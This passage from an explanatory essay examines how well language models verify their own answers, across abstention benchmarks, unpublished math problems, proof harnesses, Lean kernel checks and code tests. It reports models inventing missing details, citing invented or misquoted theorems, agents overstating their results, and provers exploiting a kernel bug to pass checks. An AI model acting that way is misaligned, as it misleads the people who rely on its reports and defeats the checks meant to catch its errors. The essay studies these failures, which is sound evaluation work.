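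Kelly and colleagues don't identify the cause. Judging from how such models work, one plausible explanation is that a model converts the image into internal numbers before it starts to reason. If that conversion merges two overlapping keys into one, the model can recount many times and still find one key too few. With 17 × 24, by contrast, it has the exact figures and can check the product in a different way.

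If this is right, enlarging part of the picture and processing it again should help more than extra reasoning about the original. Another possible explanation is that training has given models much more practice at checking calculations than at checking what they see. In that case, practice with images should make longer reasoning more useful.

### A new kind of task

A model can also be given a task that it wasn't trained for but that depends on the same underlying rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

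The researchers then trained the model further on a small set of examples of a related task, predicting the force on a planet. Newton's law of gravitation determines both the orbits and the forces, so a model that had learned the law should have needed few examples, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers looked for a formula that fitted the predictions and found a nonsensical law that changed with the set of solar systems they examined.

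They found a similar weakness in models trained on the board game Othello. These models tended to treat two positions alike when the same moves were legal in both, even if the boards differed. Knowing which moves are legal is enough to predict a legal next move, but not to answer other questions about the board.

These experiments measure transfer to a new task, and none of the models judged its own answers. But they show that a check on one task can miss a flaw that appears on another. The predicted orbits were right, so comparing them with real ones would not have exposed the missing law, which became visible only when the task changed.

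Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from particular design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. It therefore started training with no information about which positions were close together, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it couldn't work out gravity, which depends on distance.

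They made three changes. The model received positions as ordinary numbers, it trained on slightly noisy data so that small errors wouldn't build up, and it saw only the most recent positions. The last change matters because of how Newton's laws determine motion:

$$\vec{r}(t+\Delta t) \approx 2\vec{r}(t) - \vec{r}(t-\Delta t) + \vec{a}(t)\,\Delta t^2$$

A model given a long stretch of a planet's orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did. A model given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration caused by gravity to predict where the planet will be a short time step later. Liu and colleagues report that the model with a long history learned Kepler's ellipses and the one with a short history learned Newton's forces.

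This is good evidence against the view that such networks can't learn a rule that applies beyond their training task. However, the researchers already knew that the next position depends only on the recent past, and they built that restriction into the model. Scientists studying an unknown law may not know which restriction to impose. They also couldn't use predictive accuracy to tell which model had learned the law, because both models predict orbits well.

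### Questions with information missing

Some questions have no answer a model could work out, and a good check should lead it to say so. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions. Some rest on a false assumption, some concern things nobody knows, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a question about how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram that doesn't state the dog's weight. The researchers made further questions by deleting everything before the final sentence of a word problem, so that a model might read only "How many glass eyes are there in total?"

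The main measure is how often a model declines to give a definite answer when it should. This is closer to self-checking than accuracy is, because the model has to notice that nothing supports an answer. The researchers compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from. Reasoning training improved accuracy on answerable questions but reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. The models often invented the missing details.

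Yet the reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *AbstentionBench* used a language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and the judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it also read the reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. So in some cases self-checking detected the problem, but the model answered anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite right answers causes this. That would fit the incentive described earlier, where "I don't know" scores no higher than a wrong guess.

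These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and later work suggests the problem isn't permanent. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports one remedy in its title, and *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single example can change when a reasoning model abstains.

Newer models still often choose an answer when none of the options is right. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions based on Arctic research, always with an option to abstain. They then replaced each right answer with another wrong one and asked again. A model that checked the options against the correct answer should have switched to abstaining.

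When the right answer was removed from the options, abstention rose by only five percentage points on average, and the rise was statistically significant for just two models. The published scores imply that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol chose the right answer about 58% of the time when it was available, but the model abstained only 2% of the time when it wasn't. ChatGPT Astra abstained far more often. When the right answer was available, it abstained 63% of the time, was right about 34% of the time and was wrong about 3% of the time. When the right answer was removed, it abstained 74% of the time and chose a wrong option 26% of the time, so only about 11 of every 34 right answers turned into abstentions.

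The models may have picked the best available option without checking whether it was good enough. They may also have reached some right answers by elimination, in which case they had no separate answer to compare with the options. No expert on the Arctic reviewed the questions, so a few of the supposedly wrong options may be defensible.

### Facts newer than the training data

A model can't recall a fact newer than its training data, but it may fail to detect that gap. *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked models about web pages published after their training data ended. Without access to documents, GPT-OSS 120B attempted most of the questions and scored 19.8%, the best result of any model tested. Nearly a third of all responses denied the question's premise. For example, a model trained before Messi joined Inter Miami might reply that he doesn't play for the club, treating the fact's absence from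 its training data as evidence against it.

*LUMOS* tested self-verification on facts inside and outside a model's training data. Ye and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in OLMo 2's training data and collected others about events after its release in March 2025. The model answered each question, then was shown the question and its answer again and judged whether the answer was correct. When the 32-billion-parameter model reasoned step by step, its judgments were right 84% of the time on academic facts from its training data and 49% of the time on one set of new facts. The researchers conclude that the model's ability to judge its own answers collapses beyond its training data.

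This conclusion has two problems. First, the researchers had removed every new question that any of three OLMo 2 models answered correctly at least once in 11 attempts without seeing the options. This was meant to exclude questions that older knowledge could answer, but it also selected questions the models were likely to fail. Without this filter, between 63% and 67% of the largest model's verdicts were right.

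Second, as in the tests of RISE, a verifier can score well by always giving the same verdict, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't account for the balance of right and wrong answers. The table compares the largest model's score with the score from always giving the same verdict. The model gave its verdicts here without step-by-step reasoning.

| Questions | Right answers | Right verdicts | Always the same verdict |
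|---|---|---|---|
| Academic facts in the training data | 83.0% | 83.8% | 83.0% (accept) |
| Web facts in the training data | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% (accept) |
| News quiz, filtered | 43.6% | 54.8% | 56.4% (reject) |
| Current events, filtered | 43.8% | 53.5% | 56.2% (reject) |
| News quiz, unfiltered | 41.8% | 66.9% | 58.2% (reject) |
| Current events, unfiltered | 60.5% | 64.3% | 60.5% (accept) |

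On facts from the training data, the model's verdicts were 84% accurate, about what it would have scored by accepting every answer. That accuracy isn't evidence of skill, though the verdicts may still have contained some information, since a verifier can match that score while rejecting a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Only on the unfiltered new questions were the verdicts clearly more accurate than giving every answer the same verdict, which is the opposite of what we would expect if self-checking collapsed on unfamiliar questions.

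The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, probably rejected nearly all of its own answers, whether or not the facts were in its training data. Its verdicts were right 28% of the time on academic facts from its training data and 61% of the time on the filtered news quiz, which covered facts it had never seen. Rejecting every answer would have scored 24% and 66%, because 76% of its answers were right in the first case and 34% in the second. Its higher score on the quiz is therefore probably due to its having more wrong answers to reject, not to better judgment of unfamiliar facts.

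Some of the unfiltered questions probably had answers that the model could infer from older knowledge, and it may have recognised which ones. After the filter removed many of these questions, the model no longer did better than giving the same verdict every time. Its success on the unfiltered questions therefore doesn't show that it could verify events it had no information about.

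## Self-verification on unpublished and unsolved research problems

A model can't have memorised the answer to a research problem if nobody has published one. The statement of a mathematical problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model could in principle find and check the answer, which it can't do for news that broke after its training. Experts can later grade both the answer and the model's decision to stand by it.

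These tests also have limits. A new answer may need only a familiar method, and most tests are small because grading takes so much of specialists' time. The testers know that an unpublished problem has a solution, and roughly how long it is, because someone has already solved it. An unsolved problem, by contrast, may be badly stated or beyond every current method, in which case a good check may have to reject almost everything the model writes.

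### Aletheia and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 problems then listed there as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own verifier, which judges proofs written in ordinary language, passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians graded these and found 12 too ambiguous to mark. The table gives their verdicts on the other 200.

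| Verdict | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not for the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

About two thirds of the solutions that the verifier accepted were therefore wrong. The verifier could still be useful, because very few of the original responses may have been right. Nobody graded the 488 responses it held back, so its exact error rates are unknown, but the figures set limits. If all 488 were wrong, 63 of the 688 solutions (9%) were technically correct, and the verifier raised this share to 31.5% among the solutions it accepted, a gain of 22 percentage points. In that case, it also accepted 137 of 625 wrong solutions, a false positive rate of 22%. If some of the rejected solutions were right, the gain was smaller and the false positive rate higher.

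The verifier's gain was at most five points when only solutions to the intended problem counted. Many of the 50 other correct solutions were trivial, because Aletheia had interpreted the problem in a way that made it easy. Some technical terms have several valid definitions, and nobody had told Aletheia which ones Bloom's site uses. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out of the problem statement. A verifier that interprets the statement the same way will approve such a solution, however carefully it checks the proof.

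Some of the problems listed as open had already been solved. Of the 13 solutions to the intended problems, Feng and colleagues classify five as apparently new, though three of these solve only part of a problem. In another five cases, Aletheia identified a solution in the literature, and in the remaining three it found a proof that turned out to exist already. One of those three problems is a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese competition. The researchers searched Aletheia's reasoning for signs that it had copied the three proofs and found none, but they couldn't rule out that it had learned them during training. A problem listed as open is therefore a weaker test of extrapolation than one whose author has kept the solution private.

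### The generate, verify and revise loop

Aletheia writes a proof, checks it and revises it, according to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Liu gives a fuller description of Rethlas, a similar system from a group of agents that Liu works on:

1. *Generate.* One agent writes a proof as a series of lemmas, ending with the theorem in exactly the words of the original problem.
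2. *Verify.* Another agent receives the proof and its references, but not the reasoning that led to them. It lists critical errors and gaps, and suggests repairs.
3. *Revise.* The first agent uses this report to write a new version. The loop ends when the verifier finds no errors and no gaps.

Hiding the earlier reasoning is meant to keep the checker from repeating what it has just read, as is hiding the draft in Chain-of-Verification. The two agents can still run on the same model and share its blind spots.

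The loop also gives a wrong proof many chances to pass. Suppose a verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs, and the generator submits ten wrong versions of a proof it can't complete. If the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The revisions may also leave only the faults that the verifier can't detect. A low false positive rate on single proofs therefore doesn't guarantee that the loop's final output is reliable.

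In one of Liu's examples, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a wrong proof for a question about algebraic groups, while Rethlas proved the result in 44 minutes using GPT-5.5. But the accepted proof had a faulty citation. Rethlas requires the generator to quote every outside theorem in full, and the theorem it needed was in a copyrighted book. The generator instead cited a survey whose version of the theorem leaves out the part the proof uses.

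Longer projects need a much stricter verifier. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, uses several agents that prove small facts and share them once a verifier accepts them. On one problem about matroids, a kind of combinatorial structure, Rethlas's own verifier rejected the drafts from three runs. Danus then solved it with 3,157 accepted facts, 499 of which the main theorem needed. If each accepted fact had an independent 0.1% chance of being false, the chance that all 499 were true would be only 61%. Liu reports that Danus's verifier occasionally accepted false facts.

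### First Proof's early results

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own research that they have solved but not published. For the first batch, in February 2026, the organisers tried ten problems on ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think. The models wrote confident proofs for all ten, but only two were right.

The AI companies' own systems did better. According to Liu, experts judged about five of the solutions from OpenAI's internal model correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. But the organisers didn't run these tests. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledged "limited human supervision", which included suggesting that the model retry promising strategies. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers also found some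 of the submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet.

They therefore ran the second batch themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), four systems had 24 hours to solve ten new problems without human help. Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. The organisers had dropped two candidate problems after models connected them to published results. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it.

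Three of the systems were harnesses, meaning software that calls a model many times, divides up the work and checks it. The fourth was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt. A solution passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or thought it needed only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Passed | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
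| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because OpenAI server errors stopped it from answering one problem. Momus's developers also reported technical faults during its run.

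All four systems solved a topology problem by finding a counterexample, which is relatively easy to check. Three solved a geometry problem by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Some of the solutions reused the labels in his paper, and two didn't cite it. ProofCouncil, however, solved a problem about a randomly disturbed heat equation with a new approach, and proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did.

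### Gaps behind citations

The referees found that the systems often proved routine steps in great detail and passed over the hardest ones. Some solutions appealed to "standard arguments" for a key claim, and others cited papers that didn't contain it.

On a problem about maps between four-dimensional boxes, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the problem's author. Guth's paper contains no such theorem, and the rest of the proof was trivial once the invented theorem was assumed.

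On the heat-equation problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof but misquoted a published result. The result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with a negligible set of exceptions, but the proof needed it to hold everywhere. This was the key point identified in the solution. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, a non-specialist would have had trouble finding the error.

A verifier that checks only whether each step follows from the previous ones can miss both mistakes, because the reasoning looks valid if the proof is assumed to state the cited theorem correctly. To catch them, the verifier has to open the source and compare the exact wording. The harnesses tried to check citations, but the referees still found many failures.

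Some systems recognised that they had failed. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it hadn't proved Guth's theorem, and the UCLA harness acknowledged the gap in its solution to the heat-equation problem. When ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the main model in both harnesses, worked alone on these problems, it presented invented or misquoted results as proofs. This is some evidence that the harnesses' checks made the answers more honest even when they didn't make them correct. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because ChatGPT was instructed, when working alone, not to return "until a complete proof is achieved". The harnesses weren't consistently honest, though. On a problem about weighted sums of random events, the UCLA harness relied on a lemma that the referees disproved with a counterexample.

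### What the harnesses added

UCLA's harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed six of the nine problems it answered, while ChatGPT alone passed four of those nine. The organisers think ProofCouncil would probably also have solved the one problem it didn't answer, since ChatGPT's solution to it was essentially flawless.

In October, First Proof (2026) published the results of a third batch, which again had ten problems, with known solutions of up to 12 pages. The referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an unanswered problem scored zero, so a system could lose points by submitting a wrong proof. A solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. The table combines the models listed in First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) with the scores reported in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted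 Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Models | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, with Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone, but it cost $1,888, while Astra cost $36. The referees judged its citations adequate in seven of ten solutions, compared with four of ten for Astra. Better checking may explain these gains, but ProofCouncil also made more attempts and used other models, and nobody tested it with its checks switched off. A harness doesn't always help, since MerLean solved three fewer problems than Astra alone even though Astra was one of its models.

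Siege, a set of instructions from Anthropic for writing proofs, submitted solutions to only five of the problems, and three were correct. Whether this caution helped depends on the five solutions it withheld. If all of them were wrong, withholding them raised the share of correct solutions from 30% to 60%. If three of them were correct, the share would have been 60% either way. Humanize used an open-weight model, and every solution it submitted contained major errors, despite the penalty for wrong proofs.

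These systems' solutions were correct far more often than the ones Aletheia's verifier had accepted ten months earlier. The models were newer, and the problems were easier to judge. The organisers had checked that each problem was clearly stated and had a fairly short proof, whereas some of the Erdős problems had faulty statements and others may have been far beyond Aletheia's ability.

### Stricter verifiers

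A verifier can be stricter if it looks for possible errors and then checks each one separately. OSVerify, another system described by Liu, does this with two agents. One divides a proof into parts and lists everything that might be wrong. The other examines each suspected error and classifies it as unreal, minor or substantial. Because the tasks are separate, the first agent can flag many possible errors without causing the system to reject every proof.

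Its developers tested it with gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, on solutions that people had marked valid or invalid. The table gives the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones.

| Solutions | Single judge | Vote of 16 judgements | OSVerify | OSVerify, second agent trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
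| Hard2Verify | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify did better than voting on all three sets, but even its best version accepted about 38% of the invalid First Proof solutions. Every method except the single judge did worst on this set, which suggests that checking research proofs is harder than checking competition proofs. The First Proof set is small, with 59 invalid and 35 valid solutions. gpt-oss-120b was not judging its own proofs, so these tests measure verification in general, not self-verification specifically.

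With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors that other AI checks missed. Liu and two colleagues used AI to write a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found one and suggested a fix. This suggests that the number of reviews a proof has passed is a poor measure of its reliability. However, this is a single example chosen by people who work on OSVerify, so it doesn't show how often the system itself misses errors.

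The same problem arises on a larger scale when a company releases hundreds of AI proofs at once. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that its internal model had attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372, and that 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others.

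The three withdrawals out of 372 can't be fairly compared with Aletheia's apparently worse record, because Feng and colleagues had graded nearly all of the solutions that Aletheia's verifier accepted, while few people had yet had time to examine OpenAI's. OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 preprints from the release. Experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. A computer checked every step of the most famous AI results, such as the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so these results are little evidence of how well a model judges its own proofs in ordinary language.

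### New calculations in physics

Models do very well on a different kind of unpublished problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 calculations collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent that could search the web and run programs, got 49 right for less than $3 each on average. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems didn't fully specify their conventions, so the grading allows for the different conventions the agents chose.

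Many of the problems change a published calculation so that nobody can guess the new answer from the old one. For example, one changes a black hole problem from five dimensions to four. To solve it, a physicist would find the earlier paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them, taking care near points where the equations break down.

The problems had new answers but could usually be solved with known methods. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems. Without web access, Astra's accuracy fell only to 92%, which suggests that it had learned many of the necessary formulas in training. The researchers also couldn't rule out leaks, because some of the specialists had used AI tools for their own solutions.

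These results are good evidence that a model can be reliable on answers outside its training data when it knows a suitable method. They don't show whether it could have recognised its mistakes. The researchers graded only final answers, and an agent that runs programs can use them to find errors. An overall accuracy of 98% would also leave just one wrong answer to test the model's judgement on.

### Inventing and judging research

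The agents did much worse when they had to invent a method than when they adapted one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human technique, which the agents' models had never seen, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents ran experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

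The agents' write-ups overstated these results. The lack of an external check can't fully explain this, because the agents could run experiments and measure the outcome. An external check keeps a report grounded only if the report accurately reflects the check's results.

Judging a research idea before anyone has tried it is harder still. *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of such tests, so the best model's result was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and a third below it.

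The models hadn't written these proposals, so *TASTE* measures their judgement of research rather than self-verification. Judging their own proposals might be harder if they favoured their own ideas, or easier if they understood them better. A model can check much less of a proposal than of a proof, because a proposal's value depends partly on what happens when someone carries it out.

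## External checks by proof assistants, code, sources and experiments

When a model's own judgement isn't reliable enough, someone can compare its answer with something outside the model. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Check | Compares the output with | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | The rules of a formal logic | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
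| Tests | Expected results for chosen inputs | The program gives those results for those inputs | Other inputs, and mistakes in the tests |
| Source | A document | The document supports the claim | Whether the document is right and up to date |
| Experiment | A measurement | The sample behaved as predicted in that trial | Other conditions, and errors of measurement |

### How Lean checks a proof

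A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Mathematicians use Lean more than any other. A Lean proof goes through three steps:

1. The author, a person or an AI, writes a formal statement and a series of commands called tactics, such as one that simplifies an expression.
2. Lean's tactics turn these commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies a rule of Lean's logic to axioms, definitions or earlier results.
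3. The *kernel*, a small separate program, checks every step.

A mistake in a tactic can't produce a false theorem, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Users therefore only need to trust the kernel, which Breitner describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) as a small trusted component. The kernel applies the same rules to new theorems as to old ones, so, unlike a trained verifier, it doesn't become less reliable on unfamiliar problems.

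Formal proofs used to take too long to write to be a routine check. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

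The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed:

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \ldots\} \;\Rightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof found with Claude. It had no accompanying paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

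1. *The statement is right.* It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, and experts had vetted it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a formal statement written before the proof existed, so nobody wrote it to suit the proof.
2. *The files compile.* Dozens of people compiled them and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *The theorem matches the statement.* Two independent tools compared it with a file containing only Mathlib's version.
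4. *The proof is valid.* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it.

In *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) compiled the files separately, which took 52 hours on a 20-core machine, and found that the theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Schiller also answered a critic who had concluded that the proof is empty because one of its geometric conditions is defined simply as "true".

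The condition is trivial, but that doesn't make the proof invalid. Suppose a certificate for 5 = 2 + 3 has two entries, one containing only "true" and the other containing a proof of the arithmetic. The second entry still proves the result even though the first contributes nothing.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the proof that runs to about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six proof-checking kernels accepted it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft still relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. Mathematicians therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is true but don't yet have a complete, readable account of why.

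### Errors in the checker

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker.

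Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the disproof exploited a different bug in each program. Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in security had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps only where its mistakes differ from the first one's.

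*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional checkers that now come with Lean. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that its method never accepts a false theorem. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so trusting it still requires trusting another checker. But a false theorem would now have to pass several checkers that are unlikely to share a bug.

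Training can also favour proofs that exploit bugs. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on a bug that let a tactic report success without the usual kernel check. Breitner has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. These observations can both be true, because rewarding accepted proofs can reinforce a trick that the model found by accident.

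### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version that looks right:

$$\forall a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\; n \ge 3 \Rightarrow a^n + b^n \ne c^n$$

In Lean, however, the natural numbers include 0. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all 0 and $n$ is 3, both sides equal 0, so this statement is false. A short proof could show this, and every kernel would accept it. A careless reader might then think the proof refuted Fermat's Last Theorem rather than a faulty translation of it.

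Other conventions can change a statement's meaning. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 = 0 and 2 / 0 = 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched 13 versions of five collections of Lean problems, about 10,000 problems in all, and found 4,833 possible faults. A program could certify 398 of them, for example by finding a counterexample. Many problems appear in more than one version, so these figures aren't error rates.

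A faulty statement is sometimes much easier to prove than the intended one, so faults are more common among proved statements than among attempted ones. Suppose an AI attempts 1,000 hard conjectures, and mistakes in translation make 20 of them easy. If it proves all 20 and 10 of the other 980, then 20 of its 30 valid proofs are for the wrong statement. Checking the proofs with more kernels wouldn't reveal these mistakes. Aletheia's trivial solutions to misread Erdős problems show the same effect in ordinary language.

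A reader may also assume that a Lean file covers more than it does. According to the Xena Project, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code come with files that don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that these files state it.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof can be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model wrote a correct proof with the right factors. The kernel's approval therefore applied to the theorem and the new proof, not to the original proof.

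They found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result requires five. They say the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's written argument, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong.

### Tests of computer code

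A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a program must count the numbers from 0 up to, but not including, a limit $h$, in steps of 3. The right formula is

$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{h-1}{3} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A model might write $\lfloor h/3 \rfloor$ instead. Both formulas give 3 when the limit is 9, so a test with that limit accepts the mistake. With a limit of 10, the numbers are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the model's formula gives 3 instead of 4.

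A proof can cover every input. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean. The agents tested each translation against the original on tens of thousands of inputs before proving theorems about it. This work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. But the proofs apply directly only to the translations, and the evidence that these match the originals comes from tests and review.

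Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software problems that checks a model's solutions by running tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a particular error message the task never mentioned. A model that relies on such a test may replace a correct solution with a wrong one.

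If the same model writes the program and its tests, running them is only partly an external check. For example, a model can wrongly include the limit in a count and write a test that expects the same wrong total. The program then passes the test despite the error.

### Checks against sources

In retrieval, a system searches for relevant documents and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model can then cite them in its answer. Checking a citation involves three questions:

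- *Does the source exist?* A program can look it up in a catalogue.
- *Does it support the claim?* A program can find an exact quotation, but someone has to interpret a paraphrase.
- *Is it right and up to date?* An article from 2022 may say that Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain, which was true then but isn't now.

*The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) mentions language models that invented biomedical references and court cases. A catalogue search can catch these, but not a real paper cited for a theorem it doesn't contain, as happened in First Proof's second batch. Even the best system in the third batch had inadequate citations in three of its ten solutions, though the rate may be quite different for everyday questions.

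Developers often use a language model to judge whether a passage supports a claim, so the check still relies on a model's judgment even though the evidence is external. A model that misread a theorem when it wrote the answer may misread it again when it checks the citation.

Agreement between sources, like agreement between a model's samples, is weaker evidence when they share an origin. Ten websites that copied one mistaken report provide no more evidence than the report itself. Failing to find a source for a claim is also weak evidence that the claim is false, especially if it concerns an event that is recent or that few people have written about.

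### Laboratory experiments

Cornelio and colleagues point out that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms. A proof assistant therefore can't settle most scientific questions, which require measurements.

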